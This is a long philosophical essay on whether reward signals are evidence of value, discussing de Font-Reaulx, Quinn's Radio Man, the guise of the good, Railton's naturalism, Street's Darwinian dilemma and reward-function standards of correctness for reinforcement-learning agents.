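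The reply in the comments is that a person can get different rewards from a drug and from the thought of taking it, and can value the two differently. Wentworth and Lorell could add that what we know about drugs gives an independent reason to distrust the reward from the drug. But pregnancy also alters reward signals chemically, and Wentworth and Lorell count its effects as a change in values. If the difference is that those effects last, then taking a drug every day for thirty years should also change a person's values.

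Wireheading makes the problem worse. Someone who presses the button all day gets the same signal every time, and no stream of signals is easier to compress. By the test of compactness, he clearly values pressing the button. Wentworth and Lorell can avoid this conclusion by giving more weight to the signals from before he found the button, but the test doesn't determine how much more. De Font-Reaulx can dismiss the bursts more easily, because he doesn't say what basic value is.

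Upbringing can also shape reward signals. One commenter imagines a child who grows up among hard-working friends and comes to feel good when she does her duty. With different parents, she might have learned to feel good when she solved a puzzle. Wentworth and Lorell can say that in either case she has the values her signals show, even though they came from other people. But people sometimes conclude that something they pursued for years was only a social script, and *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* cites such remarks as evidence that people learn about their values. This works if following the script never felt rewarding. If the script had trained someone's reward signals, it would be among her values, and she would be mistaken about them if she disowned it, unless her signals had since changed.

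### How wrong a person could be

A person can make many mistakes about a pattern in her own signals. She may underrate a dish because it contains insects, or expect to enjoy power more than she would. The discussion of *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* uses a comparison with the temperature of a gas to suggest that even a complete record of her signals might not determine what she values. In a standard model, the temperature determines how widely the particles' velocities vary. Measuring every particle would narrow the temperature to a tiny range, but slightly different temperatures could still have produced the same velocities.

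But any mistake she makes about her values would show up in her signals taken together. If the signals of de Font-Reaulx's sugar-eater favour sugar throughout its life, then by Wentworth and Lorell's test it values sugar, not health, and it makes no mistake when it chooses a soft drink over an apple. A man whose signals consistently favoured cruelty would likewise be right to think that he valued cruelty. A realist would add that he was wrong about whether cruelty is good, but Wentworth and Lorell's theory covers only what he values.

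Wentworth and Lorell's theory does better than Carruthers's on the mother who gives a kidney to her adopted daughter. They compare evolution to an author whose idea of a character differs from the one in the books. Human values are what the reward signals show, whatever evolution "intended". If the mother's reward signals reflect her love for the girl, she may be exactly right about how much the operation is worth to her.

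Kurt could also have values in a world without holiness. If his awe depended only on music and crowds, the simplest valuation would be that he valued fine choirs, and he would be wrong to think he valued holiness. But if the butcher's bone would dismay him, a good summary of his signals has to mention his beliefs about holiness, though not holiness itself.

De Font-Reaulx could therefore use Wentworth and Lorell's pattern to explain how value representations can be accurate without value realism. But they take reward to be evidence of the agent's own values, whereas he thinks it is evidence of something that agents represent as independent of themselves. Adopting the pattern would also weaken his comparison with perception, because a hut causes the light that reaches the eye, but a pattern in a set of signals doesn't cause those signals. Lorell faces the same problem with the ant dish, because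 he treats what someone values as a possible cause of a bad signal. If de Font-Reaulx adopted the pattern, externalism would be true of how people represent value but false of value itself. The shopper who picks up a melon could be right about how much it is worth to her but wrong to think that its value, like its weight, is independent of her.

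## Whether explaining action requires something good

Even if value representations can be accurate about fitness, or about a pattern in someone's reward signals, a realist might still think de Font-Reaulx has left something out. If basic value is only a quantity that regulates motivation, it explains why an agent acts but not what the agent sees in acting that way.

### Radio Man

Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that disposed him to turn on a radio whenever he saw that it was off. Philosophers call this character Radio Man. He doesn't want to hear music or news, and turning on radios isn't a means to anything else he wants. Quinn allowed that the state might help to explain, causally, why Radio Man turns on a particular radio, "but it does not make the act sensible". He thought the state gave Radio Man no reason at all to do so. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience,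 Desire, and Reasons for Action*, agree, and add that Radio Man's behaviour isn't a reflex, since he will enter a room because he believes there are radios inside, but not if he believes that someone has wired them to explosives.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives a less bizarre example from Dennis Stampe. A nervous tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault may find himself serving that way. He is disposed to do what he thinks will produce a double fault, but he doesn't want to double-fault.

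Quinn's complaint depends on the difference between explaining an action and justifying it. In Bernard Williams's example, a man drinks petrol that he mistakes for gin and tonic. His action makes sense given what he believes, although the facts count against it. In the terms of *Desire and What It's Rational to Do* (Shaw 2021), it is rational but not correct. Quinn thinks that Radio Man's behaviour, by contrast, does not make sense even from Radio Man's own point of view.

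Smithies and Weiss defend this verdict on the general principle that someone has a reason of this kind only if she could rationally conclude, on reflection, that she has it. However long Radio Man reflects, he will find nothing that favors turning on radios. Noticing that he keeps doing it does not give him a reason to do it again.

Measuring the strength of Radio Man's pull towards turning on radios does not make his action any more sensible. Suppose his pull towards a silent radio has a strength of 5 and his pull towards lunch a strength of 3. He turns on the radio and then eats, as we would predict from these strengths. They also regulate his motivation in proportion to their size, as de Font-Reaulx's short definition of basic value requires. Calling the quantity "value" can make his action seem sensible, because someone who expects a lot of value from an action presumably sees some point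 in it. If we called it Q instead, we would want to know what point he saw in pursuing Q.

De Font-Reaulx can reply that Radio Man's 5 isn't an estimate of anything. Kurt would stay at home if he learned that the saint's bone came from a butcher, whereas nothing Radio Man could learn about radios seems to bear on his pull towards them. This reply deals with Radio Man as Quinn describes him, but we can imagine another man whose pull does respond to evidence. He wants as many radios as possible to be playing, and he ignores any radio he knows has a flat battery. Like Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, he pursues a definite goal, but it is still hard to see why he bothers to turn radios on.

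### Seeing something as good

Many philosophers think Radio Man's problem is that he doesn't see a playing radio as good. According to the guise of the good, a view with roots in Plato and medieval philosophy, to desire something is to see it as good in some way. McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, sets out the usual argument. When people act on a desire, their action normally makes sense to them. Radio Man's action doesn't make sense to him, but it would if the smooth motion of the dial struck him as pleasant. So a desire must present its object as good in some way, which a mere disposition doesn't do.

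Defenders of this view disagree about what kind of seeing it involves. Alex Gregory holds that a desire is a belief that one has a reason to do something. This explains why someone may stop wanting a third coffee when she remembers that it would make her feel sick. But people can go on wanting what they no longer believe they have any reason to pursue. Shaw imagines Tom, who wants a slice of cake only for its chocolate coating. A scientist then alters him so that chocolate will cause him pain and no pleasure. Tom believes this, yet he still feels drawn to the cake.

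Stampe instead holds the perceptualist view that wanting a thing is like perceiving it as good. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them, and Tom's cake can keep looking good in the same way. Sergio Tenenbaum places the goodness in the attitude rather than in what the attitude is about. On this version, Tom represents eating the cake in a favourable way, without needing to have the thought "eating this cake is good".

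Graham Oddie defends a view like Stampe's in Lauria and Deonna's collection *The Nature of Desire* (2017). He contrasts Radio Man with Radiowoman, who turns on just as many radios. A playing radio seems good to her, and she feels satisfied when one comes on, so it makes sense for her to turn radios on. Oddie points out that this view is neutral about whether anything really is good. Value might consist in facts about desires, be independent of them, or not exist at all, in which case every desire is an illusion.

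If a demon had planted Radiowoman's liking for radios, turning them on would still make sense to her until she found out. Oddie is less sure that the liking would give her a good reason to turn them on. He also doubts that desires would give anyone genuine reasons if nothing were good. So real value might be necessary to justify what people do, while the appearance of value is enough to explain it. De Font-Reaulx could accept this version of the guise of the good without becoming a realist.

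### Feeling as contact with value

On a stronger version, agents must be in touch with value that really exists. Johnston (2001), in *The Authority of Affect*, comes close to this. He argues that feelings can disclose value much as sight discloses shape, and that this is why they make actions intelligible. He adapts Quinn's example to a man who has a strong urge to turn doorknobs anticlockwise but no interest in opening doors or in how the knobs feel, and asks what this man would need to make sense of his own behaviour.

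A belief that turning knobs is worthwhile might not be enough. Johnston describes a lecturer who is teaching the philosophy of sport for the eighth time and begins to hear his own words as if he were overhearing a stranger in a bus station. He still believes that the course is good for his students, and he finishes the lecture by willpower, but it feels hollow. Feeling discomfort when he resisted the urge and pleasure when he gave in, as Johnston imagines a compulsive hand-washer does, wouldn't be enough for the knob-turner either. He doesn't need to approve of his urge, since a chess addict may wish that he could stop playing and still know exactly what he sees in the game. Johnston concludes that the knob-turner lacks any feeling of the appeal of what he does.

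These cases support the view that things must seem good to an agent. Johnston relies on a comparison with perception to show that the agent must also be in touch with real value. Someone who suddenly had detailed convictions about what was happening next door would be baffled by them unless she had seen or heard something, such as a conversation through the wall. But a convincing hallucination of voices would make her convictions as intelligible to her as real voices would. Likewise, Radiowoman's planted liking makes her behaviour as intelligible to her as a perception of real value could.

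Johnston discusses an objection like this, which he calls a version of the argument from illusion. An illusion of value can motivate people as effectively as real value can, so real value seems to have no part in explaining what they do. The argument from Kurt has the same structure. Johnston replies that such reasoning implies that only the contents of our minds ever explain what we do, and so leads to scepticism about the external world. A hallucinated hut, for example, would attract a tired walker as strongly as a real one. This is a good reply to anyone who concludes that value doesn't exist, but de Font-Reaulx concludes only that we can explain Kurt's behaviour without it. We still need real huts to explain why walkers find shelter, and a realist would have to show that real value explains something comparable.

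Johnston's most interesting evidence is that most people are revolted by the idea of injuring someone and would want to keep the revulsion if it began to fade. He thinks this is because the revulsion presents injury as bad whether or not anyone is revolted by it. The knob-turner has no such reason to keep his urge. Johnston's explanation seems right, but people could want to keep the revulsion even if it presented injury incorrectly. Anyone to whom injury appears bad in itself will regard losing the revulsion as becoming blind to that badness. De Font-Reaulx's externalism also predicts this, because it holds that people represent value as independent of themselves.

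Johnston also observes that when we explain away one apparent value, we usually take another for granted. A Freudian might say that a man thinks his lover is wonderful because he finds her sexually attractive and feels guilty about it. The Freudian seems to assume that she really is attractive. But an error theorist can say that she attracts him without claiming that her attractiveness is a real value.

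Finally, Johnston worries that thinking of value as a projection of their own feelings encourages people to turn their attention to themselves. As an example, he quotes Martin Buber's memory of stroking a grey horse when he was eleven. One day Buber noticed how much fun the stroking was and became conscious of his hand, and his friendship with the horse was no longer the same. Perhaps thinking of value as a projection does have this effect, but a theory can be true even if believing it is bad for people.

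### Wanting without seeing anything good

Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, in another chapter of Lauria and Deonna's collection, argue that people can desire things without evaluating them. They don't think it helps to add that turning on radios seems good to Radio Man. Quinn's example rules out his liking it for the sake of music or anything else, so it would have to seem good to him in itself, which is at least as puzzling as his behaviour. They add that his goal may well be absurd, but "pursuing an absurd goal is still pursuing a goal".

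Döring and Eker would decide whether Radio Man has a goal by looking at how his disposition fits into the rest of his life. People tend to form intentions and long-term plans around what they desire, whereas compulsions get in the way of their plans. If Radio Man keeps missing his train because of radios and feels that the behaviour isn't really his, he has an urge rather than a goal. If he chooses his route to work for the electrical shops and keeps Saturdays free for radios, he has a goal. Lauria and Deonna ask whether having such a policy would make anyone's behaviour less puzzling. It probably wouldn't, because we can tell from his plans what he is trying to do but not what he sees in it.

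Döring and Eker also give more ordinary examples of desire without evaluation. Someone in a long meeting may want to tell a joke she knows is offensive and unfunny. Pauline, who loves the cinema, wants to see a new film that critics either adore or hate. She will regret going if the film is bad, and she has no idea whether it will be, so she has no opinion about whether seeing it would be good. Someone in a dreamless sleep still wants to live a long life, although nothing seems good to her at the time.

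The sleeper is a problem for Stampe and Oddie, who identify desires with appearances. De Font-Reaulx can say that the sleeper's brain stores an estimate while she sleeps. He can also explain Pauline's desire. Suppose she thinks the film is equally likely to be a masterpiece, worth 10 to her, or a fiasco, worth −4. Her expected value for seeing it is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3, so she wants to go even though she suspends judgement about whether she will be glad she did.

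Arpaly and Schroeder's reward theory explains what is odd about Radio Man without mentioning goodness, real or apparent. On this theory, to desire something is to treat it as a reward, and something counts as a reward if it sets off a certain kind of learning. Pober recounts their example of Juan, a beginning dancer who steps back at the right moment and sees his partner smile. If the smile produces a learning signal that makes him more likely to step back next time, he wants her to smile, or wants what the smile signifies, such as her approval. Radio Man has only a disposition to turn on radios. He doesn't want them on, so his behaviour doesn't show that someone can desire something without seeing it as good.

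Pober mentions a harder case, in which Radio Man's reward system produces the right signal when, and only when, he turns on a radio. The reward theory then implies that he wants radios on. Quinn could repeat his complaint, since a learning signal that Radio Man never notices gives him nothing to say in favour of radios. Addiction may provide real cases of this kind. According to a review of Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, much research indicates that people can greatly want addictive substances that bring them no actual or expected pleasure. We naturally say that such an addict wants the drug, which supports the reward theory as an account of wanting. But she may find her behaviour as baffling as Radio Man ought to find his.

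### From making sense to real value

To show that intelligible action requires real value, a realist could argue as follows.

1. An action makes sense only if its aim seems good to the agent.
2. Nothing can seem good to an agent that has no grasp of goodness.
3. No agent can grasp goodness unless something is good.
4. Some actions make sense.
5. So something is good.

This conclusion falls short of value realism, because the goodness might depend on minds, as the price of a diamond does. A realist would need a separate argument to rule that out.

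Döring and Eker would reject the claim that an action makes sense only if its aim seems good. They are probably right if "makes sense" means that we can see what goal the agent is pursuing. If it means that the agent sees some point in the action, Radio Man is good evidence for the claim. But a theory of motivation also has to cover actions that the agent sees no point in, since something causes Radio Man to turn on radios. De Font-Reaulx could therefore accept the claim and add that basic value also explains some of these actions.

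Animals and small children pose a problem for the claim about grasping goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that rats seem to want to get away from cats but don't seem to represent anything as good. Shaw imagines young Uma, who wants ice cream at a restaurant. She can't yet think about what justifies a choice, but her choice makes as much sense as an adult's. Tenenbaum's version of the guise of the good avoids this problem, since a child could have a favourable attitude to ice cream without having the concept of goodness. A realist could also say that Uma grasps goodness in some very basic way. But if such an undemanding attitude is enough, it is harder to believe that no one could have it unless something really were good.

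This leaves the claim that no one could grasp goodness if nothing were good. People can think about ghosts although there are none, so having an idea of something doesn't generally require that it exist. A realist can answer that people build the idea of a ghost from other ideas, such as being dead and being see-through. The idea of goodness may be too simple to build this way. If so, perhaps we can get it only from contact with good things, as we get the idea of red from seeing red. Johnston similarly compares specific values, such as a particular kind of charm, to the colour cherry red.

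This is probably the realist's best defence, but the comparison with colour also suggests a reply. Johnston quotes Galileo, who thought that colours exist only in the animals that perceive them. Whether or not Galileo was right, people who have had the experience of seeing red can think about red. In the same way, the experience of things seeming good could be enough to give people the idea of goodness.

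Kurt can make sense of his walk to the shrine in a way that Radio Man can't make sense of his own behaviour. If asked why he was going, Kurt could talk at length about how wonderful holiness is. His figures of 8, 5 and 0 don't capture this if they are only amounts of holiness. Another man could have the same figures and be drawn to shrines as Radio Man is drawn to radios. To understand Kurt, we have to add that holiness seems worth pursuing to him. De Font-Reaulx can add this, because he thinks that people represent value as something that, unlike weight, motivates them directly. But then some quantities that regulate an agent's motivation can't play the role he gives to basic value.

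Holiness can seem worth pursuing even if it doesn't exist. A realist could still say that Kurt learned what goodness is from his friends and his dinners, then mistakenly applied the idea to holiness. We could test this by imagining an exact copy of Kurt in a world where nothing is good. He would walk to the same shrine and talk about it in the same words. If people can grasp goodness only when something is good, his words would express no thought about goodness and his walk would make no more sense than turning on radios, which is hard to believe. But many realists would deny that such a world is possible, because they think any world with the same pains and friendships as ours would contain the same goods and evils. Error theorists think our own world is one where nothing is good. So the example won't persuade either side, although it shows what a realist has to accept in order to use the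 argument.

Whether Kurt has a good reason to go to the shrine is a further question. Smithies and Weiss think that feeling attracted to something gives a person some reason to pursue it, since they are concerned with what makes sense from that person's point of view. On their view, Kurt has a reason to go even if nothing is holy. But for anything to really count in favour of the walk, there has to be something good about it, even if only the fresh air.

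## Which theories of value the functional account allows

Philosophers disagree about what would make the fresh air on Kurt's walk good. De Font-Reaulx's functional account of basic value leaves the question open, apparently on purpose. In online comments signed "paul dfr", he distinguishes what people desire from what is desirable, but takes "no stance" on what makes things good or bad. He allows that they might be good or bad only because of our norms.

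His explanation of motivation is compatible with all the main theories of value. But those theories disagree about what would make a value representation accurate, and some fit the idea that reward is evidence much better than others.

### Irreducible goodness

Non-naturalist realists think that goodness is a real feature of the world, but not one that any science could describe. G. E. Moore made this view famous in the early twentieth century. As *The Many Moral Realisms* (2014) explains, he thought that some moral terms were too simple to define, and that hedonists who define goodness in terms of pleasure commit a "naturalistic fallacy". Someone can know that another drink would be pleasant and still wonder whether having it would be good.

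On this view, a mouse is right to value cheese at 1 if eating the cheese has exactly that much goodness, and animals might detect this goodness through feelings. Hammond (2019) defends a view of this kind about people in *Feeling values*. When Hammond asks students to justify their belief that suffering for its own sake is bad, they end up saying that it feels that way. They hardly ever say this about two plus two being four. Hammond argues that some emotions are perceptions of irreducible values, and that these values make our evaluative judgements true.

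Reward signals could be evidence of irreducible goodness even if goodness doesn't cause them. Non-naturalists, as Street describes them, don't think that facts about value cause anything, so on their view goodness doesn't cause a reward signal in the way that a hut causes the light that reaches a walker's eye. But a falling barometer is evidence of a storm because low pressure causes both. Similarly, the damage that a burn does to the skin could both set off a negative reward signal and make the burn bad. As Rossi and Tappolet note, realists generally agree that two situations can't differ in value without also differing in some natural respect. A signal that responded to the right natural facts would therefore be a good guide to value. The non-naturalist still has to explain why our signals should respond to those facts and not to others.

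### What is good for a sick traveller

Naturalist realists identify facts about value with natural facts, much as chemists identify water with H₂O. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Clear fluids would help, but he finds the idea of them distasteful.

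To find out what is good for Lonnie, Railton asks us to imagine Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie's body and circumstances and makes no mistakes in reasoning, and to ask what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's place. He would choose clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie whether or not Lonnie wants them. Facts about Lonnie's body and surroundings make them good, not Lonnie-Plus's choice, which is a response to those facts. Similarly, a perfectly informed physicist might give a radioactive sample a one in five chance of decaying at a certain rate, but the physicist's opinion doesn't determine the chance.

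Railton thinks a realist about value should show that value exists independently of our opinions and can influence them. Lonnie's story illustrates both. He drinks the milk and feels worse. Then he sees a sign for 7-Up, drinks several bottles because the taste is familiar, and wakes up much better. After a few more trips like this, he comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, though he may never learn why they help.

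This is very close to what evidentialism needs. Suppose milk is really worth −4 to Lonnie and clear fluids 5, but he expects 6 from milk and 1 from clear fluids. If how he feels after drinking each gives him signals of −4 and 5, and his learning rate is 0.5, one glass of milk lowers his estimate for milk to 1, and one bottle of 7-Up raises his estimate for clear fluids to 3. He now prefers clear fluids. De Font-Reaulx, commenting as paul dfr, recommends Railton's paper, and Railton sat on his dissertation committee.

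Railton admits that this kind of learning is unreliable. The effects of a drink may come hours later, and a culture can teach people to want things that are bad for them. Some people's desires never adjust to their most basic interests. But his theory explains how they could be mistaken. The agent whose signals respond to sugar is wrong about soft drinks if a fully informed version of it would want its actual self to want apples, so de Font-Reaulx doesn't have to stipulate that its target is health. An animal with complete knowledge of its own physiology could hardly count as a mouse, but facts about a real mouse's body could still determine what is good for it.

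Railton calls his view value realism, but Street classifies it as antirealism. In her example, a long life is good for Ann because Ann, if fully informed, would want to want one. If Ann's attitudes changed so much that even full information wouldn't make her care about a long life, it would no longer be good for her. A realist in Street's sense would say it was still good for her. By Street's standard, Lonnie can be wrong about milk even if no value exists independently of all our attitudes. Railton's view implies that cruelty could be good for someone with the wrong sort of constitution. He accepts this, and says we can still object to cruelty on moral grounds.

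Kurt-Plus would know that nothing is holy. If Kurt also cares about music and company, Kurt-Plus might still want him to go to the shrine. If Kurt cares only about holiness, it is hard to see what Kurt-Plus could want for him, and perhaps nothing is good for Kurt at all.

### Responses, reflection and attitudes

Dispositional theories require less of the agent. On a simple version, something is valuable if it would produce a favourable response in normal conditions, just as sugar is sweet if it normally tastes sweet. A mouse's estimate of cheese's value is then accurate unless the mouse is ill or drugged. But the sugar-eater's estimates are accurate too, because sugar pleases it in normal conditions. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* suggests that a person's values are patterns in her own reward signals, and this view also makes the sugar-eater's estimates accurate.

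Constructivists think that what is valuable for an agent depends on the attitudes she would have after some procedure, such as bringing all her judgements into balance. Kurt's estimates could therefore be wrong now and correct after enough reflection. Constructivism doesn't work for mice, which can't carry out the procedure. It also may not provide the stable target that de Font-Reaulx wants, because if Kurt's pilgrimages change the judgements he brings to reflection, they may change what is valuable for him as well as what he believes about it. His austere cousin, who sees awe as a sign of vanity, might reflect just as carefully and end up with different values, and both of them would be right.

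Expressivists such as Simon Blackburn deny that calling something good describes it. On their view, when Kurt says that holiness is wonderful, he expresses his admiration for it. Blackburn also tries to show that people who are only expressing attitudes can still talk about truth and error, a programme he calls quasi-realism. "Kicking dogs would be wrong even if everyone approved of it" sounds realist, but Blackburn takes it to express moral disapproval of kicking dogs that doesn't depend on what anyone approves of.

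If Blackburn is right, someone who says that Kurt's 8 for the shrine is too high is expressing a lower regard for shrines. De Font-Reaulx could talk about accuracy in this way without being a realist, but he couldn't use such accuracy in his proofs, because they treat basic value as a quantity that an agent's signals depend on. Expressivism is also mainly a theory of evaluative thought and language, which mice presumably lack. An expressivist could hold that Kurt's praise of holiness describes nothing and still agree with Carruthers that a mouse's pleasure represents adaptive value.

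### If nothing is good

J. L. Mackie, the best-known error theorist, thought that evaluative judgements are claims about objective values, and that no such values exist. In a passage that Rossi and Tappolet quote, he says that they would be "of a very strange sort, utterly different from anything else in the universe". Unlike knowing an ordinary fact, knowing that something was good would be enough to make people see that they should pursue it and feel driven to do so.

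De Font-Reaulx's theory makes this a little less strange. On his account, the representation of value moves the agent, so goodness itself doesn't need any power to attract people. Rossi and Tappolet give a similar answer in terms of emotions, which normally come with motivation. This removes one of Mackie's reasons for rejecting objective values. But it also supports his explanation of why people mistakenly believe in them, because people could easily attribute to the things they value a pull that comes from their own minds.

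Externalism is the view that agents represent value as independent of themselves. Combined with error theory, it seems to imply that all value representations are false, because they would be about objective value and there would be none. A mouse that values cheese at 1 and a cat at −50 would be wrong about both, since the correct figure is at best 0. A mouse indifferent to both would be right, even though its indifference to cats could get it killed.

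This is an odd result for a theory that compares value with distance, since animals often represent distance correctly. If animals had only ever been right about value when they didn't care, we would have little reason to think that they represent value at all.

An error theorist might answer that the mistake is harmless. Someone who thinks that objects are intrinsically heavy can still lift rocks on Earth. Similarly, the first mouse still predicts its reward signals correctly and stays away from cats. Mackie denied objective values but spent much of the same book discussing how people should live. The mistake would also be harmless to de Font-Reaulx's explanation of behaviour. But his claim that experience can make estimates more accurate would lose its point, because the more an agent learned about value, the less it would want anything.

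It is more plausible that mice don't make this mistake. A mouse may treat the value of cheese as independent of itself without treating it as independent of all minds. An error theorist could object that a mouse also sees shapes without thinking about minds, and would be wrong if there were no shapes. This is fair, but we would then need a reason to think the mouse's state is about objective goodness rather than, say, nourishment, and nothing the mouse does provides one. People are different, since the nun may well believe that her prayers would be worth the lost sleep even if everyone thought them pointless. It isn't absurd to suppose that she is wrong about that, or that most people make the same mistake.

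### The Darwinian dilemma

Realists can avoid the conclusion that all our value representations are mistaken, but they have to explain why those representations would be even roughly accurate. Street argues that evolution makes this very difficult to explain.

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. A realist must say either that this influence has some relation to the independent truths about value or that it has none.
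3. If it has none, selection has pushed our values in directions that have nothing to do with the truth, and most of them are probably mistaken.
4. If it has some relation, the realist must say that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp those truths.
5. But we can explain why our ancestors came to have their values more simply and more clearly without supposing that those values were true.
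6. So a realist has to accept either a far-fetched scepticism or a bad scientific explanation.

As evidence for selection's influence, Street points out that people in very different cultures think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that kindness deserves kindness in return. Creatures that thought the opposite would have left few descendants. She thinks selection mainly shaped simpler tendencies, such as the pull a bird feels towards feeding its chicks, and that our judgements grew out of these rather than being inherited whole. Innate reward signals are the sort of thing she has in mind, so the dilemma applies to them more directly than to our considered opinions.

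If selection has no relation to the truth about value, our values could be true only by luck. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Careful reflection can't correct our values, because we can test them only against other values that selection also shaped.

De Font-Reaulx's learning rules don't help. Street imagines that we had evolved more like lions, so that men often felt called upon to kill children they hadn't fathered. Suppose killing such a child gave these men a reward signal of 5, whereas it gives us one of −50. After enough experience, their estimates would settle at 5 and ours at −50, and both groups' prediction errors would average zero. If the value of such a killing is independent of everyone's attitudes, at most one of these estimates is correct, and neither group could tell which from its signals.

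The realist may prefer to say that selection favoured creatures who could detect value, but Street replies that this is much less clear than it sounds. An animal that can't detect a fire may burn to death, but failing to detect an irreducible truth about value causes no such physical harm. She thinks valuing one's children works more like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Parents who felt they should look after their children did so, and therefore left more descendants, whether or not the feeling was correct. This also explains tendencies that many of us now reject, such as caring less about members of other groups.

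De Font-Reaulx's result about temporal-difference learning requires reward signals to be unbiased, and Street's argument also gives us a reason to doubt that they are. Selection adjusts them to whatever helps animals reproduce. If feeding a hungry stranger is really worth as much as feeding one's own child but does nothing for one's fitness, selection will tend to make the reward signal for feeding the stranger too weak.

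### Realist replies

Naturalists can say that value consists in natural facts, and that natural selection could have equipped us to detect them. Street answers that we would still need to know which natural facts are the valuable ones, and we can only work that out by relying on values that evolution gave us. Her objection doesn't apply to Railton's theory, but only because his theory isn't realist by her definition.

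Other critics defend the idea that we can track value. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that all three main objections to this idea fail. *Tracking the Moral Truth* accepts that selection doesn't track moral truth, but argues that individual organisms could still have evolved the ability to do so, just as people can do astrophysics although it never helped their ancestors survive. Street replies that astrophysics extends simpler abilities to understand our surroundings, and that selection did favour those. An ability to detect independent value would also have to start from something simpler, and the realist would have to explain where that came from. According to *Reason monolithism* (2023), T. M. Scanlon's form of realism needs no tracking relation, but faces another version of the dilemma.

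Pain is the realist's best example. Natural selection made injuries hurt, and if pain is bad by nature, the realist can easily explain how we recognise something bad when we feel it. Street replies that this depends on what "pain" means. If pain is a sensation that people could enjoy, it no longer seems bad for a patient who takes a drug that makes it delightful. If a sensation counts as pain only when the sufferer dislikes it, its badness seems to depend on that dislike, which Street treats as an evaluative attitude. A realist can reasonably answer that the dislike is part of the pain, and that the whole experience is bad whatever the sufferer or anyone else thinks of it.

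This answer is convincing against Street, but it doesn't help an evidentialist much. If the unpleasant feeling is itself the bad thing, it isn't evidence of something else that is bad. In another chapter of his dissertation, De Font-Reaulx argues that reward signals are different from felt pleasure or displeasure. A reward signal could then be evidence that a situation will hurt. This only partly avoids the problem, because pain is only one of the many things whose value people estimate.

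Rossi and Tappolet offer a more general reply. On their view, which they call sentimental realism, emotions are perceptions of value. Someone is admirable if admiration would represent her correctly, but whether she is admirable doesn't depend on what anyone feels. They try to show that emotions are right more often than not, even though selection shaped them for other purposes.

Rossi and Tappolet start from the claim that what helps an individual survive and reproduce usually contributes to its well-being. Fear of snakes helped our ancestors stay alive, and survival is necessary for well-being. So emotions that increased fitness mostly favoured things that were good for the individual. Rossi and Tappolet then argue that things with positive value, such as joyful things, also tend to be good for the individual. If values can have effects, they think, the best explanation of why our emotions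 promote well-being may be that these emotions are reliable perceptions of value.

Fitness and well-being plausibly go together, at least roughly. Rossi and Tappolet say that anyone who denied this would hardly be talking about well-being. Their further step is weaker, because if fitness and well-being usually go together, selection for fitness already explains why our emotions promote well-being, without appeal to the perception of value. Emotions that are right more often than not can also still be biased, so de Font-Reaulx would have to rely on reflection to correct the remaining errors, as Rossi and Tappolet do.

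### Good for us

De Font-Reaulx's suggestion that evolution steers us towards what is substantively good for us requires a weaker claim than sentimental realism, because being good for someone is not the same as being good from every point of view. He could accept the link between fitness and well-being without accepting sentimental realism.

Whether de Font-Reaulx's suggestion makes him a realist depends on what he means by "good for us". If he meant only that something helps us reproduce, he would have no reason to call it normatively substantive. He might mean what Railton means. Railton points out that creatures who felt no better when their needs were met would probably have died out, so it is no coincidence that people often come to want what is good for them. De Font-Reaulx could say this without believing in value independent of all our attitudes. But if he thinks that some things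 would be good for us even if we wouldn't want them with full information, he is a value realist in Street's sense and has to answer her dilemma.

Neither reading undermines his reply to the objector. He denied that his account of basic value committed him to realism, but he could still be a realist for other reasons. Someone could also accept his explanation of motivation and reject his suggestion about evolution, though they would then have less reason to trust their reward signals.

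### Standards and authority

Even an accurate estimate of basic value might not give an agent a reason to act on it. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, show how easily a reward function provides a standard of correctness. An action is good relative to such a function if it brings a positive reward, and right if it belongs to a policy that brings the most reward overall. A visit to the dentist can therefore be right although it is bad at the time. These terms apply to any reward function, whatever it rewards.

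In an example by Abel and colleagues called "Cake or Death", a machine doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill three of them. Baking earns a reward of 1 if baking is ethical, and killing earns 3 if killing is ethical. The machine can also ask a companion first. Suppose it thinks both possibilities are equally likely, the wrong choice earns 0, and asking carries no penalty. Baking at once has an expected reward of 0.5, killing at once 1.5, and asking first 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. So the machine asks, and then does whichever the companion says is ethical.

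This machine treats the answer as evidence of a hidden quantity, as an evidentialist agent should. If the answer is "kill", its estimate that killing is worth 3 is accurate. As Knoks and Slavkovik point out, killing is then the best and right thing to do by the standard of its reward function. But hardly anyone would conclude that the machine has a good reason to kill three people. The reward function determines what counts as correct for the machine, but it doesn't determine what anyone should do.

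Knoks and Slavkovik distinguish several standards of this kind, including morality and self-interest, which can give different verdicts on the same action. They note that philosophers dispute whether there is a further standard that takes all the others into account. If there isn't, Kurt's walk might be right for his health and wrong for his family, and there would be no answer to whether he should go, all things considered.

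A standard can also be real and still fail to motivate someone. Railton adapts Hume's example of a sensible knave, who cheats whenever it suits him. The knave understands justice and agrees that his attitude is unjust, but he asks, "What is that to me?" Railton accepts that the knave may have no reason to be just, even though there are facts about what justice requires.

Irreducible goodness might not have authority either. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that someone who knew all about normative properties could still wonder whether to consult them. Clarke-Doane thinks only non-cognitivists can avoid this problem, because they treat the question of what one ought to do as the question of what to do. A person settles that question by forming an intention. But an intention to kill three people would settle it just as firmly as a harmless one.

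Lonnie is in a better position than the knave, because what is good for him is connected with what he would want for himself. If he learned that he would choose clear fluids if fully informed, he would probably feel that this counted against drinking the milk. Railton allows that this change in attitude might be "merely psychological". A realist about authority would add that it does count against drinking the milk, even if Lonnie doesn't care and keeps drinking it.
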